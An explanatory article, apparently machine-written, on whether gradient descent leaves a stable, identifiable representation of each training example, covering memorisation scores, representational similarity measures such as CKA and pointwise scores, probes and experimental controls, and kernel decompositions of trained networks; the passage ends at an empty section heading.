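# Does gradient descent give each training example a stable representation? The evidence and the tests

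## What it would mean for a network to hold a stable representation of each training example

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Gradient descent is the standard method for setting them. A computer runs some training data through the network, measures the error in its output, moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. A training example is one item of that data, such as an image with its label or a passage of text.

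Only the weights remain after training, yet a language model can sometimes recite a training passage word for word, which suggests that the weights retain something of the passage. Gradient descent may give every training example a stable representation, meaning an identifiable mark inside the network that survives further training and comes back when someone trains the network again. This claim is stronger than it sounds, and it is easy to test a weaker one by accident. General theory does not settle whether it is true. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, 2026) argues that such a theory is emerging but describes it as aimed mainly at "coarse aggregate statistics", which mostly obscure single examples.

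### A network with four weights

Suppose a network takes in one number x and returns one number y. In between sit two hidden units. Each multiplies x by its own weight and passes the result on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it isn't (a rule known as ReLU). The output is a weighted sum of the two results:

h₁ = max(0, w₁x),  h₂ = max(0, w₂x),  y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂

The starting weights are w₁ = 1, w₂ = −1 and v₁ = v₂ = 0.5. The numbers h₁ and h₂ are activations, and the pair (h₁, h₂) is the representation of x at that layer. Large networks have billions of weights, and because they have many layers, an input has one representation per layer. The arithmetic inside each layer is much the same.

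Now take a training example A, with input 2 and target 3. Its representation is (2, 0) and the output is 1, which is too low. The loss is a number for how wrong the output is. Here it is half the squared error, so A's loss is 2. The per-example gradient lists how fast A's loss rises as each weight increases: −2 for w₁, −4 for v₁, and 0 for the other two weights, because the second unit is off. Gradient descent steps against the gradient:

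new weights = old weights − ε × gradient

The learning rate ε sets the size of the step. With ε = 0.1, w₁ goes from 1 to 1.2 and v₁ from 0.5 to 0.9. The output for A rises to 2.16, and the loss on A falls to about 0.35. A copy of the four weights saved at this point is called a checkpoint.

In practice, a step rarely uses only one example. *Detailed Derivation of The Backpropagation Algorithm* (2026) explains that a step on a single example takes little computation but is noisy, since it may increase the errors on other examples, while a step on the whole dataset is slow and needs a lot of memory. The usual compromise is to use a small group of examples, called a mini-batch. In plain gradient descent, the mini-batch gradient is the sum or average of the per-example gradients, so each example still contributes its own term to the step.

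### Activations and weight changes

Example A could have left a mark in two places, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Having activations for A is not enough, because any input produces activations in any network. A's representation was (2, 0) before any training, and the input 7, which is in no training set, has the representation (7, 0). Showing that the activations are rich in detail doesn't help much either. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how well a simple decoder could rebuild a layer's input from its activations in 13 trained image networks, then replaced that layer's weights with random ones and measured again. Averaged over layers, reconstruction was better with random weights in 10 of the 13 networks, although several of the gaps were too small to mean much. Similarly, *Automated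 Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that several common scores for interpretable features extracted from activations do not always separate a trained language model from one with random weights. We therefore need to know how training changed A's activations and whether A itself caused the change.

The other place is the weights, where A's step added 0.2 to w₁ and 0.4 to v₁. This is A's weight trace, the change in the weights due to A. Unlike the activations, it exists only because A was in the training data. The trace is harder to measure over a whole run, because A's first step changes the weights used to compute every later gradient. A's full effect therefore includes changes in the other examples' updates. A clean measurement would compare the final weights with those from an otherwise identical run without A, but doing this for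 every example in a large dataset would take too much compute. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) reduce the compute needed by calculating, at a series of checkpoints, the share that one text sequence would have in a single weight update.

A trace is also much less than a stored copy. Every example with a positive input changes the same two weights as A does, so after a few hundred such changes, nobody can work out A's contribution from the total.

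### Four claims in one

At least four claims must be true for a network to have a stable representation of each training example, and any one of them could be false while the others are true.

*Specificity* means that the mark belongs to this example and not just to its class, or to some rule it follows. Let B be an example with input 4 and target 6, which fits the same rule as A (multiply by 1.5). Before A's step, B's loss is 8. After it, B's loss is about 1.4, though B has played no part in training. Much of what A left behind is therefore a mark of the rule. The natural test is to leave the example out. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026) gives the usual score, which goes back to the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman:

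mem(x, y) = P(correct on x | x in the training set) − P(correct on x | x left out)

The probabilities are taken over the random choices made in training. A typical photograph of a cat should score near 0, because the network can learn to label it correctly from the other cat photographs, while a photograph of a cat labeled "truck" can score near 1.

*Persistence* means that the mark survives further training. Suppose C has input 1 and target 0, which breaks the rule. One step on C after A's step pulls w₁ back to 1.10 and v₁ back to 0.77. A's representation shrinks from (2.4, 0) to (2.2, 0), and its loss rises from 0.35 to 0.85. Eichin and colleagues found a similar effect in language models. Updates from other data tend to work against memorised sequences that occur many times in the training text, but have little effect, on average, on those that occur only a few times.

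*Reproducibility* is about repeated training. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, including the starting weights and the order of the data. Another seed might start with w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 1, and A's representation would then be (0, 2) instead of (2, 0). This difference doesn't matter, because the two units have only swapped places. A fair comparison has to ignore such changes of coordinates, and similarity scores are designed for this. It also needs a baseline from untrained networks. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) examined randomly initialised versions of 79 image architectures and found that even these share some structure when they process the same images, although it differs strongly from what trained networks share. Agreement between two trained networks is meaningful only where it exceeds what untrained networks share.

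*Recovery* means that the mark comes back after a disturbance. The idea is clearest for a function that can be applied repeatedly to its own output. For example, f(x) = 1 + x/2 has a fixed point at 2, since f(2) = 2. Applying f repeatedly from 3 gives 2.5, 2.25, 2.125 and so on, approaching 2, which makes 2 an attractor. With f(x) = x, every number is a fixed point but none is an attractor, because a disturbed value stays where it is. Some small networks turn their training images into attractors. An image classifier returns a label, which it can't take as input, so recovery has to mean something else, for instance that A's representation returns after someone perturbs the weights and resumes training.

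Persistence is weaker than recovery. A mark may last only because nothing happened to disturb it.

### Memorisation, generalisation and a perfect fit

Generalisation is correct behaviour on examples that were not in the training set, as with B above. Memorisation is fitting or reproducing an example by means of information specific to it, beyond what general patterns in the data would give. English verbs need both. A model can get "jumped" from "jump" by rule, but it has to learn "went" separately. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, turn this into a solvable model. A rule generates most of the training labels and the rest are random. The memorisation error is the fraction of the randomly labelled training examples that the network gets wrong, and the generalisation error is its error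 rate on new inputs that follow the rule. With enough spare capacity a single network can keep both low. (The four-weight network has no such capacity. It cannot fit A and C at once.)

A perfect fit does not prove that a network has stored an example. If training continues on A alone until w₁v₁ = 1.5, the network exactly fits A, B and every other positive input that follows the rule. Someone who had only the weights could not tell whether the training set contained A, B or a thousand other examples on the same line. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) make the same point with arithmetic in *How much do language models memorize?*. A model that gives the right value for 2¹⁰⁰ may have seen the answer in training, or it may be able to multiply.

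Ordinary text has the same ambiguity, since a model can reproduce predictable passages it never trained on. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) prompted the language model OLMo 2 32B with the openings of Wikipedia passages. It produced the exact next ten tokens (words or pieces of words) for passages outside its training data about 24% as often as for passages inside it. Cooper and colleagues therefore accept reproduction as evidence of memorisation only when the model gives the passage a higher probability than it gives comparable text from outside the training data.

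Random labels remove this explanation, because there is no rule to find, but they still don't show that the network works like a lookup table. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained 20 networks from different starting weights on the same images with the same random labels. The networks came to agree almost perfectly on the training images, yet made confident, contradictory predictions on new ones. If they had all looked up the nearest training image by the same measure of distance, they would have agreed on the new images too. Each network could still have had its own lookup table, though a second result makes the simplest version of this doubtful. The more randomly labelled images the dataset contained, the fewer passes through it the network needed to learn them. Separate entries in a table should not help each other like that. Attri and Guth did not identify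 the mechanism.

Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2020), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, make a useful distinction between fitting training points and memorising them. In their terms, a function that passes through every training point has memorised the points only if they can be recovered from the function alone.

### The loss landscape

We can also picture each setting of the weights as a location on the ground, with the loss as the height above it. These heights form a surface called the loss landscape, and gradient descent moves downhill on it. A minimum is a point where the slope is zero and no small step leads lower.

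On example A alone, the loss is ½(2w₁v₁ − 3)². It is zero wherever w₁v₁ = 1.5, so the lowest points form a valley floor. The settings (w₁, v₁) = (1.5, 1) and (3, 0.5) are both on this floor and give the same output for every positive input. Curvature is how quickly the slope changes as the weights move in a given direction. It is zero along the valley floor, but in the steepest direction across the valley it is 13 at the first setting and 37 at the second. Settings that behave the same on positive inputs can therefore be in gentler or sharper parts of the landscape. A wide basin is a region around a minimum where the loss rises slowly in most directions.

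With more weights and a limited training set, weight settings with equally low loss can also behave differently on new data. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to differences in the internal algorithms that training happens to produce. It therefore matters which low-loss setting a run reaches, but we need not refer to any single training example to explain which one it is.

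### Three accounts

On the *individual-storage* account, a trained network stores something for each training example. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, gives this account a mathematical form, in which the weights are a "superposition of the training examples" and the network answers a query by comparing it with all of them at once and summing the results. The coefficients in this sum depend on the query, which Domingos acknowledges is unlike an ordinary kernel machine, so the sum is not a plain list of stored items. In the account's strong form, each example should leave a mark that disappears if the example is left out of training, even when similar examples remain. The mark should also last through later training and reappear when the network is retrained with a new seed. A weaker form would let each run arrange its examples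 differently.

On the *shared-features* account, only what many examples have in common becomes stable. Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, attribute generalisation to the alignment of per-example gradients. In the four-weight network, for example, the gradients of A and B point in exactly the same direction at the starting weights, so their steps add up, whereas C's gradient points the opposite way and the majority outweighs it. The account predicts that representations of classes and rules will persist across checkpoints and recur across seeds. The details of a single example should be weakly represented and easily overwritten unless the example keeps appearing in training.

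The *landscape* account attributes stability to the shape of the loss surface, with no stored examples. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) takes an extreme version of this account, without gradient descent. It draws a large network's weights uniformly at random from all settings that fit the training data. If some small network can explain the data, the paper proves that the random large one will probably generalise, with an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n for n training examples. This is because there are vastly more ways to build the small network's function into the large one than there are ways to fit the data and generalise badly. A version of the result holds even when an adversary has corrupted some of the labels. Such a draw is impossible in practice, so the theorem doesn't describe real training, but it does show that good generalisation alone is not evidence of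 stored examples. On the landscape account, whether a representation lasts or recovers should depend on the curvature around the weights, and different training methods that reach the same region should give similar results.

Some of the best recent work combines these accounts. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, start from the finding that the loss on a single memorised example is sharply curved in a direction that differs from one example to the next. These directions look flat in the average over many examples, while the directions that examples share stay curved. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, tested the idea on an image classifier that had also memorised 500 images of random noise. They kept only the first-layer weight components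 along the 45 or so directions to which the network's output was most sensitive on average. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed near its maximum, but the network got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. So in that layer, shared features and example-specific information occupied partly separate directions in the same weights. The same procedure on the last layer did not separate them at all.

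## How to measure whether an example's representation has changed

The simplest way to test whether an example's representation has changed is to record the model's activations on that example at two checkpoints and compare the two vectors. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. However, this score can be 0 even when nothing that matters about the representation has changed.

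Suppose a layer has two units, whose activations can be negative. It represents a picture of a cat as (3, 1), a dog as (1, 2) and a truck as (2, 6). At a later checkpoint, it represents them as (−1, 3), (−2, 1) and (−6, 2). Every vector has turned by 90 degrees, so each has cosine similarity 0 with its old value (for the cat, 3 × −1 + 1 × 3 = 0). The distances between them are the same as before: 2.24 between the cat and the dog, 4.12 between the dog and the truck, and 5.10 between the cat and the truck. If the next layer's weights have turned in the same way, the network's output hasn't changed.

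Real networks behave similarly, though less exactly. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained image classifiers on a series of tasks while mixing in stored examples from earlier tasks. The activation vectors for images from the first task drifted steadily, although accuracy on that task stayed high. The pattern of similarities among the images was much more stable than the vectors.

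### Three ways to discount a change of coordinates

Let X be a table of the old representations, with one row per picture and one column per unit, and let Y be the same table at the later checkpoint. Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection R that brings the old rows as close as possible to the new ones:

best R = the R that minimises ‖XR − Y‖

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. Before alignment, the squared differences between the old and new vectors add up to 110. Rotating the old vectors by 90 degrees reduces this sum to 0.

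Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) skips the alignment and compares relations between examples instead. The first step is to subtract each unit's average over the examples, which turns the old vectors into (1, −2), (−1, −1) and (0, 3). The next is to take the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives a table K:

| | cat | dog | truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 5 | 1 | −6 |
| dog | 1 | 2 | −3 |
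| truck | −6 | −3 | 9 |

The later checkpoint has its own table, L. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, with each one treated as a single long list of numbers:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² × √Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

A rotation preserves every dot product, so L equals K and CKA is 202 / (√202 × √202) = 1. Doubling all the activations would also leave CKA at 1, but it would change the Procrustes result unless X and Y were first put on the same scale.

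The third remedy, nearest-neighbour overlap, looks only at which examples are close together. For each example i, it takes the k closest examples at each checkpoint and counts how many are on both lists:

overlap(i) = |Nₖ(i) ∩ N′ₖ(i)| / k

With k = 1, the cat's nearest neighbour is the dog, the dog's is the cat and the truck's is the dog, both before and after the rotation, so all three overlaps are 1. They would still be 1 if, instead of the rotation, only the truck had moved, from (2, 6) to (2, 60). This measure can therefore miss a large movement by an example that was already far from the others.

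None of these measures tests recovery after a disturbance. For small networks that output images, researchers can test recovery with the Jacobian, the matrix of the network's derivatives.

### One changed example among a thousand

A set of 1,000 pictures might have 500 cats packed closely around (1, 0) and 500 trucks around (−1, 0). If, at the later checkpoint, one cat has moved in among the trucks and the other 999 pictures are where they were, that cat's representation has changed about as much as it could.

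CKA is 0.996. Only the first coordinate matters here, so CKA reduces to the squared correlation between its old and new values, and reversing one value in 1,000 barely changes it. Procrustes alignment leaves a squared error of about 4, compared with a total squared length of 1,000 for the old vectors. The average nearest-neighbour overlap, with k = 10, is about 0.997. All three measurements suggest that the representations were stable, which is true for 999 pictures but not for the one that moved.

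Relying on an aggregate score is a serious problem when testing whether each training example has a stable representation, because the score can be high even if a small minority of examples have lost theirs. These could be exactly the unusual examples that a network has to memorise.

### Scores for single examples

Kolling, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Representational Similarity*, proposed a score that applies the idea behind CKA to one row at a time:

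PNKA(i) = cosine between row i of K and row i of L

Row i contains the dot products of example i with every example in the set, so the score is high when i has the same relations to the others at both checkpoints. After the 90-degree rotation, all three pictures score 1. Among the 1,000 pictures, the cat that moved scores −0.998 and every other picture scores 0.998. (The average is 0.996, which hides the change again.)

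Kolling and colleagues computed the score for pairs of image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. CKA for these pairs was above 0.9 at the last hidden layer, but about 710 of the 10,000 test images had a pointwise score below 0.85. The two networks' labels disagreed most on these images, and the networks misclassified most of them. This is good evidence that a low score reflects a real difference in what the networks do with an image.

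The score still depends on the other examples being compared. If most of them move, an example that stayed put can get a low score. Saha, He and Khosla (2026) criticise it for this in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, and also because each score applies only to one particular pair of models. Their method uses Procrustes alignment on one set of inputs to rotate many networks' representations into a shared space. It then applies the same rotations to new inputs and averages the cosines between the networks' representations of each one. An input's score therefore doesn't depend on which other new inputs are in the test. The same approach should work for two checkpoints if one fits the rotation on other examples and then measures how far the example of interest has moved.

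Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, scored an image by how much its 50 nearest neighbours in one model overlapped with those in several others. They then trained a small network to predict this score from a single model's representation of the image. For three different vision models, the predictions had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.75 with the measured scores, so agreement between models depends partly on the image. Saha and colleagues found that images typical of their category score higher than odd or cluttered ones, which is a likely reason. A low score for one training example may therefore reflect how unusual it is and have little to do with what happened to it in training.

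### Probes trained at one checkpoint and applied at another

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to extract some piece of information from a layer's activations. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) distinguishes a frozen probe, fitted once and applied unchanged at other checkpoints, from a refitted probe, trained again at each checkpoint.

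In the three-picture example, a probe could use the rule "truck if the second activation is above 4". After the rotation, the second activations are 3, 1 and 2, so the frozen probe misses the truck even though CKA is 1. A refitted probe could use "truck if the first activation is below −4" and classify all three pictures correctly. When a frozen probe fails and a refitted one works, the information is still there but in different coordinates. If both fail, the information is either gone or in a form that kind of probe can't recover.

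Probes can also detect losses that CKA misses, because CKA gives most of its weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose a layer's first unit is 1 for cats and −1 for trucks, and its second is 0.1 for pictures taken by day and −0.1 for those taken at night, with equal numbers of all four combinations. If the second unit then outputs 0 for every picture, a probe for day and night falls from perfect accuracy to chance, but CKA between the old and new representations is 1/√1.0001, or about 0.99995. If networks distinguish individual examples by similarly small activations, those activations could all disappear with almost no change in CKA.

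*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2026) contains a real case of CKA's insensitivity, although it involves no probes. The paper damaged image features by resampling them, then measured the error in how the features followed a rotation of the image. This error ranged from 0 to 0.236, while CKA stayed between 0.998 and 1.

Frozen probes vary widely in how long they remain accurate. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that their performance fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of further training. A linear map with a shift, fitted on unlabeled pairs of old and new activations, restored performance in all nine cases, so the information was still there. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. Drift in real models can therefore include stretching and shearing, which Procrustes alignment counts as changes in the representation even when a linear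 map could fully undo them.

In other settings, frozen probes still work well. *Represented but misread* (2026) moved probes for authorship between base language models and their post-trained versions. The probes lost little accuracy at positions within the text, but more at the position where the model forms its answer. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) trained probes to forecast how well a model would do on benchmark questions. One type, trained at step 400,000, still scored 0.74 at step 2,627,000, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a similar test, another type dropped from 0.67 to 0.56. The probe's design therefore matters too, and a failure does not necessarily mean that the representation has changed much.

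A more basic limitation for single examples is that a probe is trained on many examples, so it normally learns a property that many of them share, such as being a cat. A frozen probe can show that it no longer classifies a particular picture as a cat, but a correct classification doesn't show that the network has kept anything specific to that picture. Model stitching, which feeds one network's activations into another's later layers, has the same limitation.

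### Criticism of similarity scores

CKA can be high even when two representations are unrelated. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that its chance level grows with the ratio of units (d) to examples (n). For random numbers with equal variance in every direction, the chance level is roughly d/(n + d), so two unrelated tables of such numbers, each with 1,024 examples and 4,096 units, would have a CKA of about 0.8. The chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1) for k neighbours, regardless of the layer's width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 examples, that is about 0.01. Picking the best match among many pairs of layers inflates the scores further.

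Their remedy is to shuffle the rows of Y, so that the cat's old vector goes with, say, the truck's new one, and compute the score again. Doing this a few hundred times shows what scores chance produces. If τ is the level that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed, the corrected score is

max(0, (score − τ) / (1 − τ))

With τ = 0.6, a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.75, and a raw score of 0.55 becomes 0. Gröger and colleagues used this correction to test the claim that vision and language models represent the world more similarly as they improve. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. CKA also has a direct correction for small samples, which *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found effective.

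Shuffling is less useful for comparing two checkpoints of one run, because we already know they are related. In the resampling experiments above, CKA was about 14 times its shuffled level but still did not reflect the damage.

CKA can also be misleadingly low. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function and still have a CKA close to zero, because they duplicate different units. For instance, suppose two unrelated units carry equally strong signals. If a layer in one network has 100 copies of the first unit and one of the second, and a layer in the other network has one copy of the first and 100 of the second, their CKA is 2 × 100 / (100² + 1), or about 0.02, even though both layers contain the same information.

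Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no formula can estimate CKA or the squared Procrustes distance from a sample without bias. As an alternative for small samples, they analyse an existing measure that does have an unbiased estimate, the squared difference between the two centred tables of dot products. The estimate's error shrinks as the numbers of examples and units grow, at a rate that doesn't depend on how complex the inputs are. But the measure gives one number for the whole set, so it can't identify which example's representation has moved.

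Other papers find the usual scores good enough for particular tasks. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) used CKA to predict how much of its earlier ability an image-and-text model would keep after fine-tuning. CKA measured after one epoch had a rank correlation of 0.959 with the final outcome. *The Geometric Canary* (2026) reports that Procrustes distance exaggerates tiny changes and CKA underestimates changes spread over many directions, yet both measures were about 99% as good as a perfect detector on its test for subtle drift. These results concern predicting or detecting change in a whole model, for which an average is appropriate, but a claim about each training example requires a per-example score.

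### The controls a sound test needs

Probes need a baseline from an untrained network of the same architecture as much as similarity scores do. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows that a probe on a language model with random weights can predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. According to *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024), Cui and colleagues found in 2022 that similarities among the inputs can produce high CKA similarity even between two random networks.

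Another useful check is how much the input alone can explain. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad (2026), in *Do Knowledge- and Reasoning-Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?*, trained probes to tell knowledge questions from reasoning questions in five language models. The probes worked well in all five, but a similar classifier given only the question text did nearly as well, and the difference was not statistically significant.

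The most important control is a set of matched examples left out of training. Kolling and colleagues and Si and Qin all measured representations of held-out images, so their results describe how networks represent images in general and can't reveal a trace of any training example. To look for such a trace, a researcher could randomly choose which of several similar pictures go into the training set, then compare how stable the representations of the included and excluded pictures are after training. If they are equally stable, the stability comes from shared features. Random assignment also keeps the lower scores of unusual images from biasing the comparison.

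If two runs continue from the same checkpoint and differ only in the order of the data, the difference between an example's final representations gives a noise floor, the amount of change that comes from chance alone. Resampling the examples within a single run doesn't measure this. Rahimi Noshanagh and Dehghani Amirabad tracked how far apart two language models placed knowledge and reasoning questions during training. The separation fell from 0.275 to 0.156 in one and rose from 0.252 to 0.323 in the other, so studying only one run would have suggested a trend that did not hold in the other.

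Finally, thresholds need to be fixed in advance. The figure of 710 dissimilar images depends on a cutoff of 0.85. Testing examples one by one makes this worse, since a 5% significance level applied to 10,000 unchanged examples will flag about 500 of them. Mutlu (2026) avoids some of these problems in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*. He trained 20 pairs of small networks on the same digits, first in different orders and then identically. Before comparing representations, he defined matching behaviour as at least 97% accuracy for both networks and a gap of no more than 0.2 percentage points. Sixteen pairs qualified, and their CKA averaged about 0.86 over two layers. He had also decided beforehand to count newly trained probes as equivalent if their accuracies differed by less than half a percentage point. With 500 labelled examples per digit, the average difference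 was 0.09 points, so the lower CKA did not mean that either network had lost information about the digits.

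## Theory: writing a trained network as a sum over its training examples

Comparing activations at two checkpoints can show that an example's representation changed, but not which training examples changed it. If we know every step of a training run, we can trace such changes to individual training examples by writing the trained network's output as its starting output plus one term for each training example.

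### The path kernel

Suppose a network has a single output y, and we want to explain its value for some input x, called the query. The loss L is a sum over the training examples. As the learning rate shrinks towards zero, the steps of gradient descent merge into a smooth curve, called gradient flow, along which the weights w change at the rate

dw/dt = −∇L

Here t is training time and ∇ means the gradient with respect to the weights. When the weights move, the output for the query moves too. By the chain rule, it changes at the rate

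dy(x)/dt = ∇y(x) · dw/dt = −∇y(x) · ∇L

Because the loss is a sum over examples, so is its gradient. Let L′ᵢ be the rate at which the loss rises as the output for example i rises. (For half the squared error, this is the output minus the target.) Then ∇L = Σᵢ L′ᵢ ∇y(xᵢ), and substituting this gives

dy(x)/dt = −Σᵢ L′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ),  where Kₜ(x, xᵢ) = ∇y(x) · ∇y(xᵢ)

The dot product Kₜ is the tangent kernel. A kernel measures the similarity between two inputs, and this one is large when the same change in the weights would move both outputs in the same direction. In the four-weight network, the gradient of the output with respect to w₁ and v₁ starts at (1, 2) for example A and (2, 4) for example B, so their tangent kernel is 1 × 2 + 2 × 4 = 10. Chatterjee and Zielinski's explanation of generalisation relies on the same kind of alignment between gradients.

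Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives

final y(x) = starting y(x) − Σᵢ ∫ L′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

Each training example now has its own term. Domingos then splits each term into a similarity and a weight. The similarity is the path kernel, K(x, xᵢ) = ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt, which adds up the tangent kernel along the training path. The weight is

aᵢ = −∫ L′ᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt / ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

This is an average of −L′ᵢ over training, in which the moments when example i was most similar to the query count most. The result is

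final y(x) = starting y(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

With mini-batches the formula keeps this form, but an example contributes only at the times when it is in the batch.

### Weights as a superposition of examples

On Domingos's reading, the network represents each training example by the model's gradient at that example, and the weights hold the sum of these gradients, so the storage space doesn't grow with the number of examples. He argues that storing examples this way helps explain why networks sometimes reproduce whole training instances. He also doubts that deep learning discovers new representations, since the features in his formula are the gradients of a function that someone chose in advance. Two inputs can have similar gradients without looking alike, as with the peaks of a sine wave, which can be arbitrarily far apart.

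The main objection is that aᵢ depends on the query, whereas an ordinary kernel machine gives each training example a fixed weight. For example, if training has two halves of length 1, −L′ᵢ might be 2 in the first half and 0.2 in the second, because the network has nearly fitted example i by then. The tangent kernel between example i and one query might be 3 in the first half and 1 in the second, while for another query it is 1 and then 3. The path kernel is 4 for both queries. But aᵢ is (2 × 3 + 0.2 × 1) / 4 = 1.55 for the first query and (2 × 1 + 0.2 × 3) / 4 = 0.65 for the second, so example i has no single weight that the network could have stored.

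A related problem is that the formula uses gradients at all the weight settings the network passed through, most of which no longer exist when training ends, so someone with only the finished network can't calculate the terms. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' criterion for memorisation requires that the training points be recoverable from the function alone. This is therefore much harder to achieve than writing the network in the form Domingos gives.

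### An exact version for finite steps

Real training takes steps of finite size, and the gradients change during each step. In the four-weight network, the step on A had a learning rate of 0.1, and L′ for A was −2. The tangent kernel predicts that B's output would rise by 0.1 × 2 × 10 = 2, but it rose by 2.32, from 2 to 4.32.

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, remove this error. They keep the training example's gradient fixed at the old weights, because that gradient determined the step, but average the query's gradient along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. For B, the average is (2.8, 4.4) instead of (2, 4). Its dot product with A's gradient is 2.8 × 1 + 4.4 × 2 = 11.6, and 0.1 × 2 × 11.6 = 2.32, which is exactly right. This corrected similarity is the exact path kernel. Summing over every step s gives

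final y(x) = starting y(x) − ε Σₛ Σᵢ L′ᵢ,ₛ K(x, xᵢ, s)

This is a sum of separate kernel machines, one for each training step. Merging them into one requires further conditions. The untrained network must give the same output for every input, which Bell and colleagues ensure by setting the last layer's weights to zero. It is then enough for L′ᵢ to stay constant throughout training. With squared error, L′ᵢ changes because the error shrinks during training.

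For classifiers trained with the standard cross-entropy loss, Bell and colleagues make L′ᵢ constant by treating the final operation, which turns scores into log-probabilities, as part of the network. The loss is then minus the log-probability of the correct class, and its derivative is −1 at every step. This is mathematically sound, but it gives a well-fitted example the same coefficient as a badly fitted one. The difference between them appears in the kernel instead, through the gradient of the log-probability, so we can't use the coefficients to identify which examples mattered most.

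The kernel also treats the same input differently depending on whether it is a training example or a query. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) does not merge the steps into a single kernel. The decomposition then stays exact under looser conditions, but the result is no longer strictly a kernel.

Bell and colleagues checked their formula on a small three-class problem, where it matched the network's outputs to within machine precision. On images of handwritten digits, they needed to average the query's gradient over many points along each step to get a close match. How much a training point contributed to a prediction did not correspond to its ordinary distance from the query, although points near the boundaries between classes contributed slightly more. They concluded that most contributions reflected an overall change in the network's internal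 representation, built from a wide range of data. This fits the shared-features account better than the idea that the network stores separate examples.

### Momentum, Adam and weight decay

Most large networks are trained with more complicated methods than plain gradient descent. AdamW, a common one, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. It also shrinks every weight a little at each step (weight decay).

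*ExPLAIND* (Eichin, Du and colleagues, 2025) extends the exact decomposition to AdamW with mini-batches. The network's output equals its starting output plus a term for each training example and a term for weight decay. Because AdamW keeps a running average of gradients, an example continues to contribute after it has left the batch. With 100 points along each step, the formula reproduced every classification made by three small networks. With 10 points, it agreed with one of them, a transformer trained on addition modulo 113, only 75% of the time. The method also worked on EuroLLM, a language model with 1.7 billion weights, where it reproduced an average loss change of about 0.0006 to within 0.00000005. That analysis examined layers and stages of training rather than single passages.

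An example's exact share of an update differs from its causal effect. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) points out that under AdamW, subtracting an example's share of the update is not the same as removing the example from the batch. Suppose that at the first step of training, two examples have gradients of 3 and 1 for a single weight. Both of AdamW's running averages start from the total gradient of 4, so AdamW divides 4 by √(4²) and the step has size 1 times the learning rate. The first example's share is three quarters of the step, so subtracting it leaves one quarter. If we instead remove that example from the batch, the gradient is 1, AdamW divides 1 by √(1²), and the step is as large as before.

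Eichin and colleagues say their framework is not designed to give causal explanations. They tested whether its scores for training examples could predict the behaviour of models trained on other subsets of the data. None of the methods they compared did well. The framework's scores did about as well as TracIn, which adds up dot products of gradients at saved checkpoints, and slightly worse than TRAK, another attribution method.

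In *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, Guo, He and Morel (2026) study the network's output averaged over the random choice of mini-batches, instead of the output of one run. They prove that this average has Domingos's form, up to an error proportional to the learning rate, for plain stochastic gradient descent, momentum, RMSprop and Adam. With momentum, a gradient's contribution decays exponentially with its age. RMSprop and Adam give less weight to directions in which past gradients were large. The proofs assume smooth networks, so they apply to ReLU networks only within regions of weight space where no unit switches on or off.

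Guo and colleagues describe training as a memory, in which the gradients hold information about the data and a query retrieves it by similarity. In their experiments, however, the gradient similarities become organised by class as training goes on, as the shared-features account predicts. An average over runs also can't show whether any two runs treat a given example the same way.

### The same network with different shares

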